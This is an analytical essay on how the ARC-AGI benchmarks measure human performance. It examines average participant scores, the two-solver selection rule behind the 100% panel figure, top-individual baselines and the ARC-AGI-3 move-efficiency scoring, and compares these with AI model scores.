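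The average participant probably solved between half and two thirds of the semi-private tasks, and 60% is a reasonable estimate. The foundation has since put data from the study online. The average on the 120 public evaluation tasks would be a more direct estimate for the hidden ones, because the three evaluation sets are about equally hard. Even that would be slightly too high for a new group. The makers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, and a few very hard tasks will have passed this filter because people who could solve them happened to try them.

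The average is almost the same for both versions, at 60% and 60.2%. This is weak evidence for ARC Prize's claim, made at the launch of ARC-AGI-2, that the new tasks keep "the same relative ease for humans", because the people who took the second version earned far more, had a strong reason to get answers right and worked in a supervised room. Online workers paid a flat $10 would probably have scored below 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

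Readers can't notice this from a single percentage for "humans". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's test. Developers must also justify summarizing human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. LeGris and colleagues give nearly all of this information. The launch table's 60% comes with the pay and the number of tries, but without an explanation of how the foundation calculated it.

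### Do the averages measure ability or effort?

Many participants may not have tried very hard, which would lower all these averages. The pay for ARC-AGI-2 gave them a reason to abandon difficult tasks. Suppose that 20 minutes into a session, a participant is stuck and thinks ten more minutes would give them an even chance of solving the task. Staying would earn them $2.50 on average. In the same ten minutes, they could try about four new test pairs at the typical pace and earn around $10, so a participant who wanted to make the most money would move on. The study also counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so it recorded a task skipped after ten seconds as a failure.

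Quick skipping probably wasn't the main cause of failure. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and the median success 2.2 minutes, so the typical failure must have lasted about as long as the typical success, or longer. A couple of minutes still isn't long for puzzles designed to require deliberate thought, and some of the people who failed would surely have succeeded if they had kept going.

In the study by LeGris and colleagues, workers had the opposite problem, as they earned little extra for doing well. They got $10 regardless of their results, and a $1 bonus depended on one randomly chosen task, so solving one more task out of five raised a worker's expected pay by 20 cents at most. About 9% of the wrong answers on evaluation tasks were copies of the test input or of one of the example grids, which someone who had given up might submit. But workers spent longer on the harder evaluation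 tasks (6 minutes 39 seconds per try) than on the training tasks (4 minutes 19 seconds), and people who were just clicking through to get paid would have had no reason to do that.

The least motivated workers could have lowered the average substantially. If everyone who solved none of their evaluation tasks wasn't trying, excluding that sixth of the group would raise the three-try average from 64% to roughly 77%. This correction may be too large because some of those people surely did try, but it also ignores workers who solved an easy task or two and gave up on the rest. Even so, 77% is below the 82.8% that o3's cheaper run achieved on the same public tasks, so a minority of idle workers isn't enough to explain why o3 scored above the human average.

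The usual reply to the objection is that real people do get bored, misread instructions and stop when a task no longer seems worth the trouble. LeGris and colleagues accept this description of their results. They write that their averages reflect how paid online workers typically perform at the pay offered, and that different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample could change the numbers. They distinguish this typical performance from competence, meaning whether people can solve the problems at all.

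An employer choosing between a model and a hired worker should care about typical performance, lapses included. Someone who wants to know whether models reason as well as people do needs to know how well people do when they are trying, and none of the three studies measured that for the average person. A model that scores above 60% has outscored typical participants under particular conditions. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the average person couldn't have solved more.

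No study has tested a representative sample of adults in any country. Participants came from American-run online job boards and from volunteers in one Californian city, and it is hard to tell whether the average adult would do better or worse than these participants.

### When models passed each average

If the expensive run counts, the o3 preview exceeded every average human score on ARC-AGI-1 on the same day in December 2024. The cheaper run exceeded only the two averages for the public evaluation tasks.

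In the spring of 2025, models were so far behind humans on ARC-AGI-2 that the choice of human average made no difference. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared o3's 3% with 60% for "typical humans off the street" and concluded that the best models were far from human-level general intelligence. The gap would also have been very large with a human average of 53% or 75%.

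The gap closed within a year. By early December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for Gemini 3 Pro with extra software, just above the lowest estimate of the human average and below the official one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% without such software, at $1.90 per task. ARC Prize had put the cost of its human testers at $17 per task and thought $2 to $5 might be achievable. Early in 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85%, well above even the 75% average that includes easy training tasks.

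The choice of average therefore changes the date when models overtook the typical participant on ARC-AGI-2 by only a few months. The best models now score above 95%, so the choice no longer affects whether they beat the average person. It can still matter for weaker models such as Grok 4.7, whose score of 61.4% is above the average in the foundation's launch table but below the average for all candidate tasks in its paper.

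## The 100% figure for a panel of people

The foundation's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 gives two scores for people, an average of 60% and a panel score of 100%. ARC-AGI-3 came with a similar claim that people can solve 100% of the games. Both 100% figures result from how the foundation chose tasks. It tested candidate tasks on people, discarded or revised those that fewer than two people solved, and then reported that at least two people had solved every remaining task. If the participants had done much worse, the benchmark would have been smaller or easier, but the figure would still have been 100%.

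### How a task gets in

The foundation tested 1,417 candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2. To qualify, a task had to be solved by "two people in two attempts or less", according to Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 summary. Their chart of solvers per task suggests that more than 300 candidates did not qualify. The foundation has kept these and half-jokingly suggested using them for an "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme".

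The foundation's accounts of the rule differ on two points, the first being how many people tried each task. The summary gives an average of 9 or 10, while the full paper by Chollet and colleagues gives a range of 2 to 10. The foundation also mentioned an average of seven around the launch, which fits the 7.3 attempts per test grid in its raw totals. The number matters because a task that only two out of ten people solved is probably harder than one that two out of two solved.

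The accounts also differ on what counted as solving a task. According to the paper, a task passed if at least two people solved "one or more sub-pairs", meaning at least one of its test grids. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, so a task could pass without anyone solving all of it. On the benchmark's web page, Chollet and colleagues write that at least two people solved each evaluation task. The 100% claim is best supported for the 360 evaluation tasks, since the foundation didn't fully test all of the 1,000 training tasks on people.

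The rule for ARC-AGI-3 is stricter. At least two of about ten players had to finish every level of a game the first time they saw it. When a game failed, its developer received completion rates for each level and video replays showing where players got stuck, and could then fix the game. The foundation tested 414 candidates and kept 135, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It also screened games for novelty and for resistance to random play, so the other 279 weren't all games that people failed to finish.

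By contrast, LeGris and colleagues tested people on existing ARC-AGI-1 tasks and didn't drop any that proved too hard. Of the 800 public tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one of the roughly ten online workers who tried them, and more than 90% by at least three. These figures could have come out much lower, so they are evidence of what people can do. The researchers add that 98.8% would probably rise with more people or more tries. A panel's score depends on its size as well as its members' ability. For example, if one person in 50 can solve a task, a panel of ten has an 18% chance of including someone who can, and a panel of a hundred has an 87% chance.

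### Ten people who all score 50%

Suppose ten people try the same ten tasks. The first person solves tasks 1 to 5, the second solves tasks 2 to 6, and so on, going back to task 1 after task 10. Each person solves five tasks, so the average, median and best individual scores are all 50%. The panel figure is 100% because each task has five solvers.

If each person solved only two tasks, arranged in the same way, every task would still have two solvers, so the panel figure would stay at 100% while every individual scored 20%. The panel figure would also be 100% if everyone solved every task, so with ten people it is compatible with any average from 20% upwards.

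Ten people working as a team wouldn't necessarily get 100% either. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that the pooled answers of five to ten people "will contain the correct answers" to every ARC-AGI-2 question. But ten people with two guesses each can produce up to 20 different grids for one question, and a team would have to choose two of them. The panel figure doesn't require that choice, because all the pooled grids are compared with the answer key. A team could check each proposal against the examples and would often recognise a good one, so it would probably do much better than its average member, but how much better is unknown because the foundation's participants worked alone.

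### How hard a task can be and still pass

A task that very few people can solve will sometimes pass because two of those people happened to try it. If a share *p* of people can solve a task and *n* people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The formula starts from 1 and subtracts the chance that nobody succeeds and the chance that exactly one person does. The table shows the result for three panel sizes.

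| Share of people who can solve the task | 5 people try | 9 people try | 10 people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| 1 in 9 | 10% | 26% | 31% |
| 3 in 10 | 47% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 98% | 99% |

With nine or ten people, the rule almost never rejects a task that half of people can solve, but it also accepts about a quarter of the tasks that only one person in nine can solve.

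Selection also makes those tasks look easier than they are. If the foundation gave 100 of them to nine people each, about 26 would pass, with an average of 2.3 solvers each. The measured success rate on those 26 tasks would be 26%, although the true rate is 11%. If nine new people then tried each of the 26, only about seven would again have at least two solvers.

A second panel would therefore probably score below 100% on ARC-AGI-2. How far below depends on how many of the candidate tasks were very hard. More than 300 candidates were rejected, so probably quite a few were very hard, and some of those will have passed by chance.

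### How many players finish an ARC-AGI-3 game

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the benchmark's 25 public games. Summed across the games, individual players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the completions. Without it, the rate is 45%.

| Game | Plays | Completions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
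| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only six of the 25 games had more than half of their players finish. The two hardest, sp80 and bp35, each had two finishers, the minimum the rule requires. If bp35's true completion rate is 2 in 14, a new group of ten players would have only a 43% chance of including at least two finishers and passing the test again.

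Completion rates understate how much of the games people understood. In bp35, another eight players cleared at least six of the nine levels. They had evidently grasped much of the game, and some may have run out of time or patience. But in ka59, three of the ten players never got past the first level.

The 42% may not apply to the hidden games, which may be harder or easier. It may also be too high for people in general, because the foundation excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort.

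Without working through these numbers, a reader could easily finish the ARC-AGI-3 paper with no idea how a typical person does. In *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, momom2 complained that the paper had no analysis of how many people solve each game, and estimated from its graphs that average human performance was between 40% and 80%. The completion rate is at the bottom of that range, though it isn't quite the same measure. The complaint about the missing average is fair. momom2 also called the contrast between people's 100% and AI's score of under 1% "basically p-hacking". That goes too far, because p-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, and the foundation set out its selection rule openly.

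### What the two-solver rule is good for

The foundation wants to find tasks that people can do and AI can't, so it only has to show that some people can solve each task without special training. Chollet and colleagues draw this conclusion from their human study, and two solvers per task are enough to support it, whatever the average score. LeGris and colleagues similarly take the fact that people can solve nearly all ARC-AGI-1 tasks as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any of them.

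Two solvers are also good evidence that a task isn't broken. A test grid can have hundreds of cells, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong, so two people working separately are very unlikely to match a faulty answer key by accident. Luck can't explain a completed ARC-AGI-3 game either, because the foundation's automated checks tried up to a million random moves, and these had to fail to beat any level after the first.

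The rule is less likely to catch small faults that don't stop people from solving a task. After testing, the foundation found and corrected wrong cells in a few of ARC-AGI-2's example grids. People had solved those tasks anyway, apparently by ignoring the wrong cells.

Model scores now provide an independent check on the rule, which seems to have kept unwinnable games out of at least the semi-private set. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter, scored 99.9% on the 55 games in that set. Later levels count for more, and in a game of ten levels, the most that any public game has, the last level is worth about 18% of the game's score. If the last level of just one such game were unbeatable, the highest possible overall score would be about 99.7%, and it would be lower if the game were shorter.

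### Comparing one model with many people

The 100% can be misread as a person's score. *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, reported that 486 random people had solved more than 150 puzzles with a perfect success rate. In fact, the benchmark has 135 games, and the 486 participants made 2,893 attempts, or about six each, many of which failed.

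The foundation's wording encourages this mistake. The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts the 100% of games that humans can solve with AI systems' scores of under 1% in March 2026. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, in any number of moves, while each AI score is for a single model, which loses marks for every wasted move. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how far models were behind people, although they were far behind at the time.

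A fairer comparison would pool the models' results too. The winner of the 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but the entries together solved 49%. This pooled score counts tasks that any one entry solved, while the human standard requires at least two people to solve each task.

The published scores of current models set a lower limit on what they would score as a panel. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 missed 4.2%, 5.8% and 6.2% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which adds up to 16.2%. A task fails the two-solver rule only if at least two of the three models miss it, so at most half of that total, about 8% of tasks, could fail. The panel would therefore score at least about 92%, and perhaps as much as 100%.

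The gain from pooling could also be small. On ARC-AGI-1, the leading models probably all fail the same one or two tasks, so pooling their answers would add nothing. People may fail for more varied reasons, so a human panel may gain more from pooling.

Even if models were pooled too, the comparison would favour people, because the foundation chose the tasks by whether people had solved them. If it had instead kept only tasks that at least two models solved, the model panel would score 100% by definition and the human panel would probably score less. To compare the panels fairly, researchers would have to test both on new tasks that neither had helped to select.

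### Tasks with more than one defensible answer

The two-solver rule is much worse at catching ambiguous tasks than broken ones. Suppose the examples in a task fit three rules equally well, and each person notices only one of them. A third of people will match the answer key. If nine people try the task, it has an 86% chance of passing, even though nobody could have worked out which answer was in the key.

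Some ambiguity is deliberate, which is one reason ARC Prize allows two guesses. Two guesses are enough if a task has two reasonable answers and the solver sees both, but with three, even a perfect solver would fail a third of the time.

Ambiguous tasks could explain the low human average. If many tasks had several good answers, people could reason well and still score around 60%, and no model could score much higher. The scores alone couldn't rule this out while the best models were still at 50% or 60%.

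GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the 120 semi-private tasks, missing the equivalent of five, which limits how many of them can be ambiguous. An otherwise perfect solver would be expected to miss five if 15 of the tasks had three equally good answers. People who noticed only one answer would fail about ten of those 15, lowering the human average by about 8 points. That average is about 40 points below full marks, so this kind of ambiguity would explain at most roughly a fifth of the shortfall. Faisal reported that the best competition entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks, so by the same reasoning about 31 of those could be ambiguous.

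Both estimates assume that models can't tell which answer the designers had in mind. But a model trained on the public tasks may have learned the designers' habits, such as which rule they tend to prefer when two would fit. A participant seeing the puzzles for the first time wouldn't know these habits, so the estimates may undercount the tasks that are ambiguous to newcomers. Even so, most of the shortfall probably comes from tasks with one best answer that many participants didn't find in the couple of minutes they typically spent looking.

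## The best individuals as the baseline

A model that beats the average person may still be behind many people. To claim that it is better than everyone, we would have to compare it with the best person, working alone on the whole test under the same rules. That person's score would also set a lower bound on the highest attainable score. For example, if somebody has scored 98%, at least 98% is attainable. ARC-AGI-1 has two scores of roughly this kind. No such score has been published for ARC-AGI-2, so nobody can yet say whether models have overtaken the best people on it.

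### Two testers at 97% and 98%

Two people attempted the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues report that they solved every task between them, so one failed three tasks and the other failed two different ones. This suggests that the failures were ordinary slips and that a perfect solver could get 100%. If the failures were random, the two would have none in common 94% of the time, so the lack of overlap isn't surprising.

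The foundation has published almost nothing else about the testers, such as how long they took or whether they had practised on the public tasks. Its leaderboard has listed the 98% under "Stem Grad". Chollet and colleagues also write that the most able people can solve more than 97% of the first version's tasks "without much effort", but they cite no other study for this.

The 98% that people quote may not always be the tester's score. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists 98% for ARC-AGI-1 in a row labelled as a panel of at least two people. The notes say the figure comes from the public evaluation tasks, whereas the two testers worked on the private ones. LeGris and colleagues found that 97.8% of the public tasks were solved by at least one worker within two tries, so the table may show a panel figure that happens to match one tester's score. Neither source fits the label exactly,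 since LeGris and colleagues required only one solver per task, and only 95 of the private tasks were solved by both testers.

The best models score 98.5% on the semi-private set, half a point more than the 98% the better tester scored on the 100 tasks of the private set. The two sets seem about equally hard for programs. The winning program of 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones, and the best prize-eligible entry of 2024 solved 53.5% and 56%. Nobody has published a similar comparison for people. Even if the sets were equally hard, a half-point difference would be well within sampling error, because the standard error of a 98% score on 100 tasks is 1.4 points.

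A perfect model would score only two points higher than the better tester, so ARC-AGI-1 can't show that a model is much better than able people. Chollet and colleagues list this among the test's limitations. The models are level with two able people on this version, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

### Nobody is known to have taken all of ARC-AGI-2

If the 120 semi-private tasks have the same mix of one-grid and two-grid tasks as the candidates, they contain roughly 160 test grids. Participants in the foundation's study attempted about 26 grids per 90-minute session, so one person would need about six sessions, or nine hours, to attempt them all. The average participant attempted 33 grids in total. At an average of 7.3 attempts per grid, only about three of those 33 would have come from the semi-private set.

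Chollet and colleagues write that "two independent human testers completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. This probably means that every task had two solvers, who could be different people each time, because the sentence refers to a chart of how many participants solved each task. It would contradict the point above if it meant that the same two people solved all 360 tasks, since the best individual score would then be 100%.

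The paper describes the variation in individuals' speed and accuracy as considerable and shows it in a chart, but gives no figures for the spread. It also reports that faster participants tended to be more accurate. However, it measures speed in solved tasks per minute, so anyone who fails many tasks counts as slow, and some correlation was inevitable. At launch, ARC Prize promised to release human data for the public tasks, but that data would not show how anyone did on the semi-private ones.

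The evidence of individual differences is better on the first version. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, a third of people solved all of their evaluation tasks and a sixth solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on each task, only 11% would solve all five of their tasks by luck, and fewer than 1% would solve none. People who quit after a task or two explain part of the excess, but there were too few of them (at most 242 of 946) to explain all of it. Some people must be well above average, through ability, effort or both. Five tasks are too few to tell how far above, since a person who solves 80% of such tasks in the long run will solve all five a third of the time.

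Testing strong solvers on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't cost much. At the $17 per task that ARC Prize recorded for its testers, the full set would cost about $2,000 per person, though strong solvers might want more. If one of them scored 97%, we would know that a person can match GPT-6.2's 95.8%.

### Would people do better if they tried harder?

The main argument for using the best individuals as the baseline is that the averages include many people who gave up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for signs of this in about 4,100 attempts at 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, using data from LeGris and colleagues. On the same task, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, and about 38% longer on the hardest tasks. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while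 others did a lot of work and still got it wrong.

The extra time could be a result of success, though, because someone who has found the rule still has to draw the answer. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the difference fell from 27% to about 13%. The data also didn't identify participants, so the long, successful attempts may have come mostly from careful people who would have done well anyway. The results fit the idea that giving up lowers the average, but we can't work out from them what the average would be if nobody gave up.

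The reasoning models in the same analysis, which were open models from 2025, showed the opposite pattern, and their failed attempts tended to be longer than their successful ones. Models like these don't stop early out of boredom, so comparing them with the average participant partly measures persistence. A capable adult with plenty of time and a good reason to finish is a fairer baseline for claims about reasoning ability.

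But this argument supports better testing conditions more than it supports picking the top scorer. The foundation could pay a random group of adults well for each correct answer, remove the time limit and report their average. That would remove most of the inattention without selecting anyone for their score.

### How much of a top score is luck

Choosing the top scorer brings a problem of its own, because the person at the top is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose 407 people, the number in the ARC-AGI-2 study, all have exactly a 60% chance of solving any task. If each tries 33 tasks, the chance that a given person solves 28 or more is about 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the 407 does so is

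1 − (1 − 0.00197)⁴⁰⁷ ≈ 0.55.

On average, the top scorer in such a group would get 84%, despite being no better than anyone else. The effect shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

| Tasks each person tries | Expected top score among 407 equally able people |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 33 | 84% |
| 120 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 65% |

All these top scorers would be expected to fall back to 60% on new tasks. Researchers can avoid the problem by picking the best person on one set of tasks and reporting that person's score on another. Using the second-best player, as ARC Prize once did for the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, helps much less, because that player would still average about 82% in the 33-task example.

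Luck matters less for the ARC-AGI-1 testers, since there were only two and each did 100 tasks. It could still have raised their scores, because a person who solves 95% of such tasks in the long run would score 98% or more on a set of 100 about one time in eight.

LeGris and colleagues use the label "human best" for the 98.8% of tasks that at least one worker solved. They suggest it as a goal for AI, much as expert play once was in chess and Go. Unlike a chess champion's wins, however, the 98.8% combines the results of a panel of workers, and no single worker achieved it.

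### Contests between top performers

Mathematics and programming contests allow a clearer comparison with the best people. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu also scored 100%. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

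In these contests, everyone faces the same full set of problems and has a strong reason to try, and the top score belongs to a real person or team. The Olympiad results still don't show whether the two AI systems are better than the seven pupils, because all of them got the maximum score. At the ICPC final, the best human team fell short of the maximum, and OpenAI's system beat it by one problem.

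Contestants have usually spent years practising on similar problems, however, so their scores reflect trained skill. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system copes without such preparation. ARC Prize contrasted the second version, at its release, with benchmarks that test "PhD++" skills, and said that easier tasks expose gaps that bigger models alone don't close. If a model fails a task that untrained people can solve, the cause can't be a lack of expert knowledge. A champion's score would have been poor evidence that the tasks are easy for people, since a champion may solve tasks that most people can't.

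This choice also limits what ARC-AGI can reveal about the best people. Chollet and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the candidate tasks that failed the two-solver rule as a demonstration of "the upper limit of human performance" on the benchmark so far. Only about ten people failed to solve each of those tasks, and they typically spent a couple of minutes on a task. A strong solver with an hour might solve many of them. Some may be ambiguous or faulty, so they would all need checking first, but the sound ones would allow a better comparison between the best people and the best models than the 120 tasks on which GPT-6.2 misses about five.

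## Efficiency compared with the typical person in ARC-AGI-3

The human baseline for each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game is the median number of moves among people who finished that level. By this measure, the best models now play far more efficiently than people. Because the baseline excludes people who got stuck, a model can score well below 100% and still do better than most people who tried the games.

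### Why ARC Prize counts moves

A program that presses keys at random will eventually finish some levels, so counting only finished levels would reward blind trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a report on an early trial of the games, distinguishes exploration moves, made to discover the rules, from execution moves, which carry out a plan. People tend to explore briefly and then execute. The program that won the trial competition, StochasticGoose, finished 18 levels but needed 255,964 moves. In one game, it started with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing.

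Efficiency could also mean using little time or computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, and uses the number of moves as a proxy for all four. This is reasonable for data and risk, because each move gives the player new information and might do damage outside a game. In a Hacker News discussion of the launch, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, a user called pptr gave the example of a machine that needs ten operations to remove a tumour that a surgeon could remove in one. But the number of moves is a poor measure of time and compute, since a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

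### From moves to a score

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how to calculate it. If the baseline player finished a level in *h* moves and the model finished it in *a* moves, the level score is

min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15).

A model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, and one that needs 25% more moves gets 64%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought inefficient play scored too high under a plain ratio.

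Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average of the level scores. It also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level | Weight | Baseline moves | Model's moves | Squared ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
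| 3 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 2.25 | 115% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 1.56 | 115% |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | not finished | – | 0% |

The weights add up to 21 and the weighted level scores add up to 14.01, so the model gets 66.7% for the game. Without finishing level 6, it could have scored at most 15/21, or 71.4%. If it had also earned 115% on level 4, its weighted average would have been 76.4%, and the limit would have reduced that to 71.4%. The final score is the plain average over all the games.

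If the model had earned 115% on level 6 too, it would have scored 100% for the game despite taking twice the baseline number of moves on level 1, because its fast levels would have made up for the slow one. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates what a total score of 100% means when it says that the model matched or beat the baseline on every level.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, because long runs are expensive. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this makes a negligible difference to the scores, since a model that finished a level at that point would get only 4% for it. But the stopped model also cannot play the later levels. In a six-level game, a model that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and matches the baseline on every other level would score 91% without the cut-off and 5% with it. It is unclear how often models would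 finish a level this late and then improve.

Some published results come from runs without this cut-off. *Kepler* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, once said there was no official cut-off, because the game server had accepted a very long replay, but has since corrected this. It also warns that its scores aren't comparable to official ones, because its agent could learn a game first and then replay a solution.

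### Where the cap applies

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level score could reach 132%. The documentation instead squares the ratio first and caps the score at 115%. The paper's description of the formula also gives 115% as the maximum.

The published scores show that the documentation is correct. *OPINE-World* (2026), another paper on a game-playing agent, reproduced 1,296 level scores from other systems' public results by applying the cap after squaring. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula for the official scoring program.

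A model therefore gets the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, whereas the paper's formula would require 13% fewer. The LessWrong user momom2, who objected to the missing average, also complained that the scoring can't measure superhuman play and is close to a binary test. The cap does hide superhuman play, but below the baseline the scoring isn't close to binary, because a model gets partial credit for each level it finishes.

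### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize ran the human study at a testing centre in San Francisco, with sessions several times a week. Its post on the results gives the number of participants as 458, while the paper gives 486. The difference may come from sessions that ARC Prize excluded for low effort. The participants were members of the public, and the staff didn't mention ARC Prize or AI testing to them.

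Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and couldn't return to levels they had completed, but they could restart the level they were on. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30.

The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes and the median failed attempt 5.9 minutes, so people who failed usually stopped long before the time limit. Participants played about nine games per session, and as with ARC-AGI-2, the bonus gave them a reason to abandon hard games.

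The bonus depended on finishing, so participants had no financial reason to save moves. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, and for many people trying something is easier than thinking it through. Some participants did restart a level after finding a solution, to finish it in fewer moves. But the baseline mostly reflects how people play without a reward for efficiency, and they could probably use fewer moves if ARC Prize paid them to.

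### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline on each level was the second-best player, and level scores were capped at 100%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid relying on an outlier. On 14 April, the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). When an even number of people finish a level, the baseline is the worse of the two middle players, so it is third place whether four or five people finished.

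ARC Prize gave two reasons. In at least one game, players could make an early choice that ruled out finishing in the fewest possible moves, and they had no way of knowing it was wrong, so a baseline set by one of the best players would partly measure luck. It had also seen people easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the old cap prevented their strong results on other levels from making up for the bad one.

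The change can make a large difference on a single level. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 80 moves, and a model needs 36. The second-best player needed 24 moves, so under the old rule the model scores (24/36)², or 44%. The median player needed 30, so under the new rule it scores (30/36)², or 69%. The same rules can be applied to the people:

| Player | Moves | Score under the old rule | Score under the new rule |
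|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 100% | 115% |
| Ben | 24 | 100% | 115% |
| Carla | 30 | 64% | 100% |
| The model | 36 | 44% | 69% |
| David | 45 | 28% | 44% |
| Emma | 80 | 9% | 14% |
| Average of the five people | – | 60% | 78% |

If ten people tried the level and only five finished it, the average score for all ten was 30% under the old rule and 39% under the new one. The model scored 69%, even though it did better than seven of the ten.

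ARC Prize reported that the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect on AI scores was small because models finished very few levels in the spring of 2026, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline is. The four leading models' scores each changed by no more than about a quarter of a point between The Decoder's launch report and the paper's 20 April version, so the half-point figure must come from a broader set of results.

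The baseline also changed less than in the example. ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public games on the same day, and *Workspace Optimization* found that the total baseline for those games rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 moves to 10,253. Some of that rise comes from changes to the games.

The new rule made no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the median player under ARC Prize's definition is then also the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which counts for more than any other level.

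### The criticisms at launch

The first scoring rule drew criticism on launch day. In the best-known list of objections, an X user called scaling01 objected that ARC Prize presented its testers as regular people but compared models with the second-best of them. An AI that played as well as a typical person would therefore score below 100%. scaling01 roughly estimated that a typical tester would score 27%, assuming they could solve 60% of the levels and needed 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best player.

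scaling01 also objected to the squaring, under which a model that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1%. Another user, famouswaffles, complained that nobody could tell what a score of 5% meant. It might come from a model that solved a few levels well, or from one that solved every level inefficiently. The formula bears this out, since a model that finished every level with about four and a half times the baseline number of moves would also score 5%.

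In the 2025 trial competition, an entry called Fluxonian finished only 5 levels but scored 8.04%, ahead of Blind Squirrel, which finished 13 levels and scored 6.71%, because Fluxonian used far fewer moves. At the launch, Symbolica (2026) reported that its agent scored 36.08% on the public games. The agent won the game ft09 outright but scored only 77.59% on it because it used extra moves.

Chollet replied in the same discussion that the score is meant to discount brute force and give more credit for hard levels than for tutorials, and that it is based on a standard measure from robot navigation. That measure, Success weighted by Path Length, multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken, but doesn't square the ratio. ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights to its scoring software only in early March 2026. The measure is therefore a precedent for counting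 moves, but ARC Prize itself chose how severe to make the penalty.

He also defended describing the testers as ordinary people. Many were unemployed or underemployed, he wrote, while other AI benchmarks often use people with doctorates. He considered the second-best result "very achievable" and thought most readers of the forum would do much better. This answers the suspicion that ARC Prize had recruited experts, but the objection to the baseline remains, because the second-best of ten ordinary people is still an unusually good player. Three weeks later, the foundation switched to the median, which fixed much of that problem.

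Several users didn't see these points as flaws. One, fc417fc802, had a higher opinion of the benchmark after reading the list. A test of how efficiently a system learns should penalize waste, and later levels require more understanding than the tutorial. The problem is mainly how the score is communicated, and ARC Prize could avoid it by publishing the share of levels finished next to each score.

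### The players who never finished

Even the new baseline is higher than what a typical participant would achieve, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who finished each level. In the public game su15, only three of the 13 players got past level 4. They alone determine the baseline for levels 5 to 9, which carry 78% of the game's weight.

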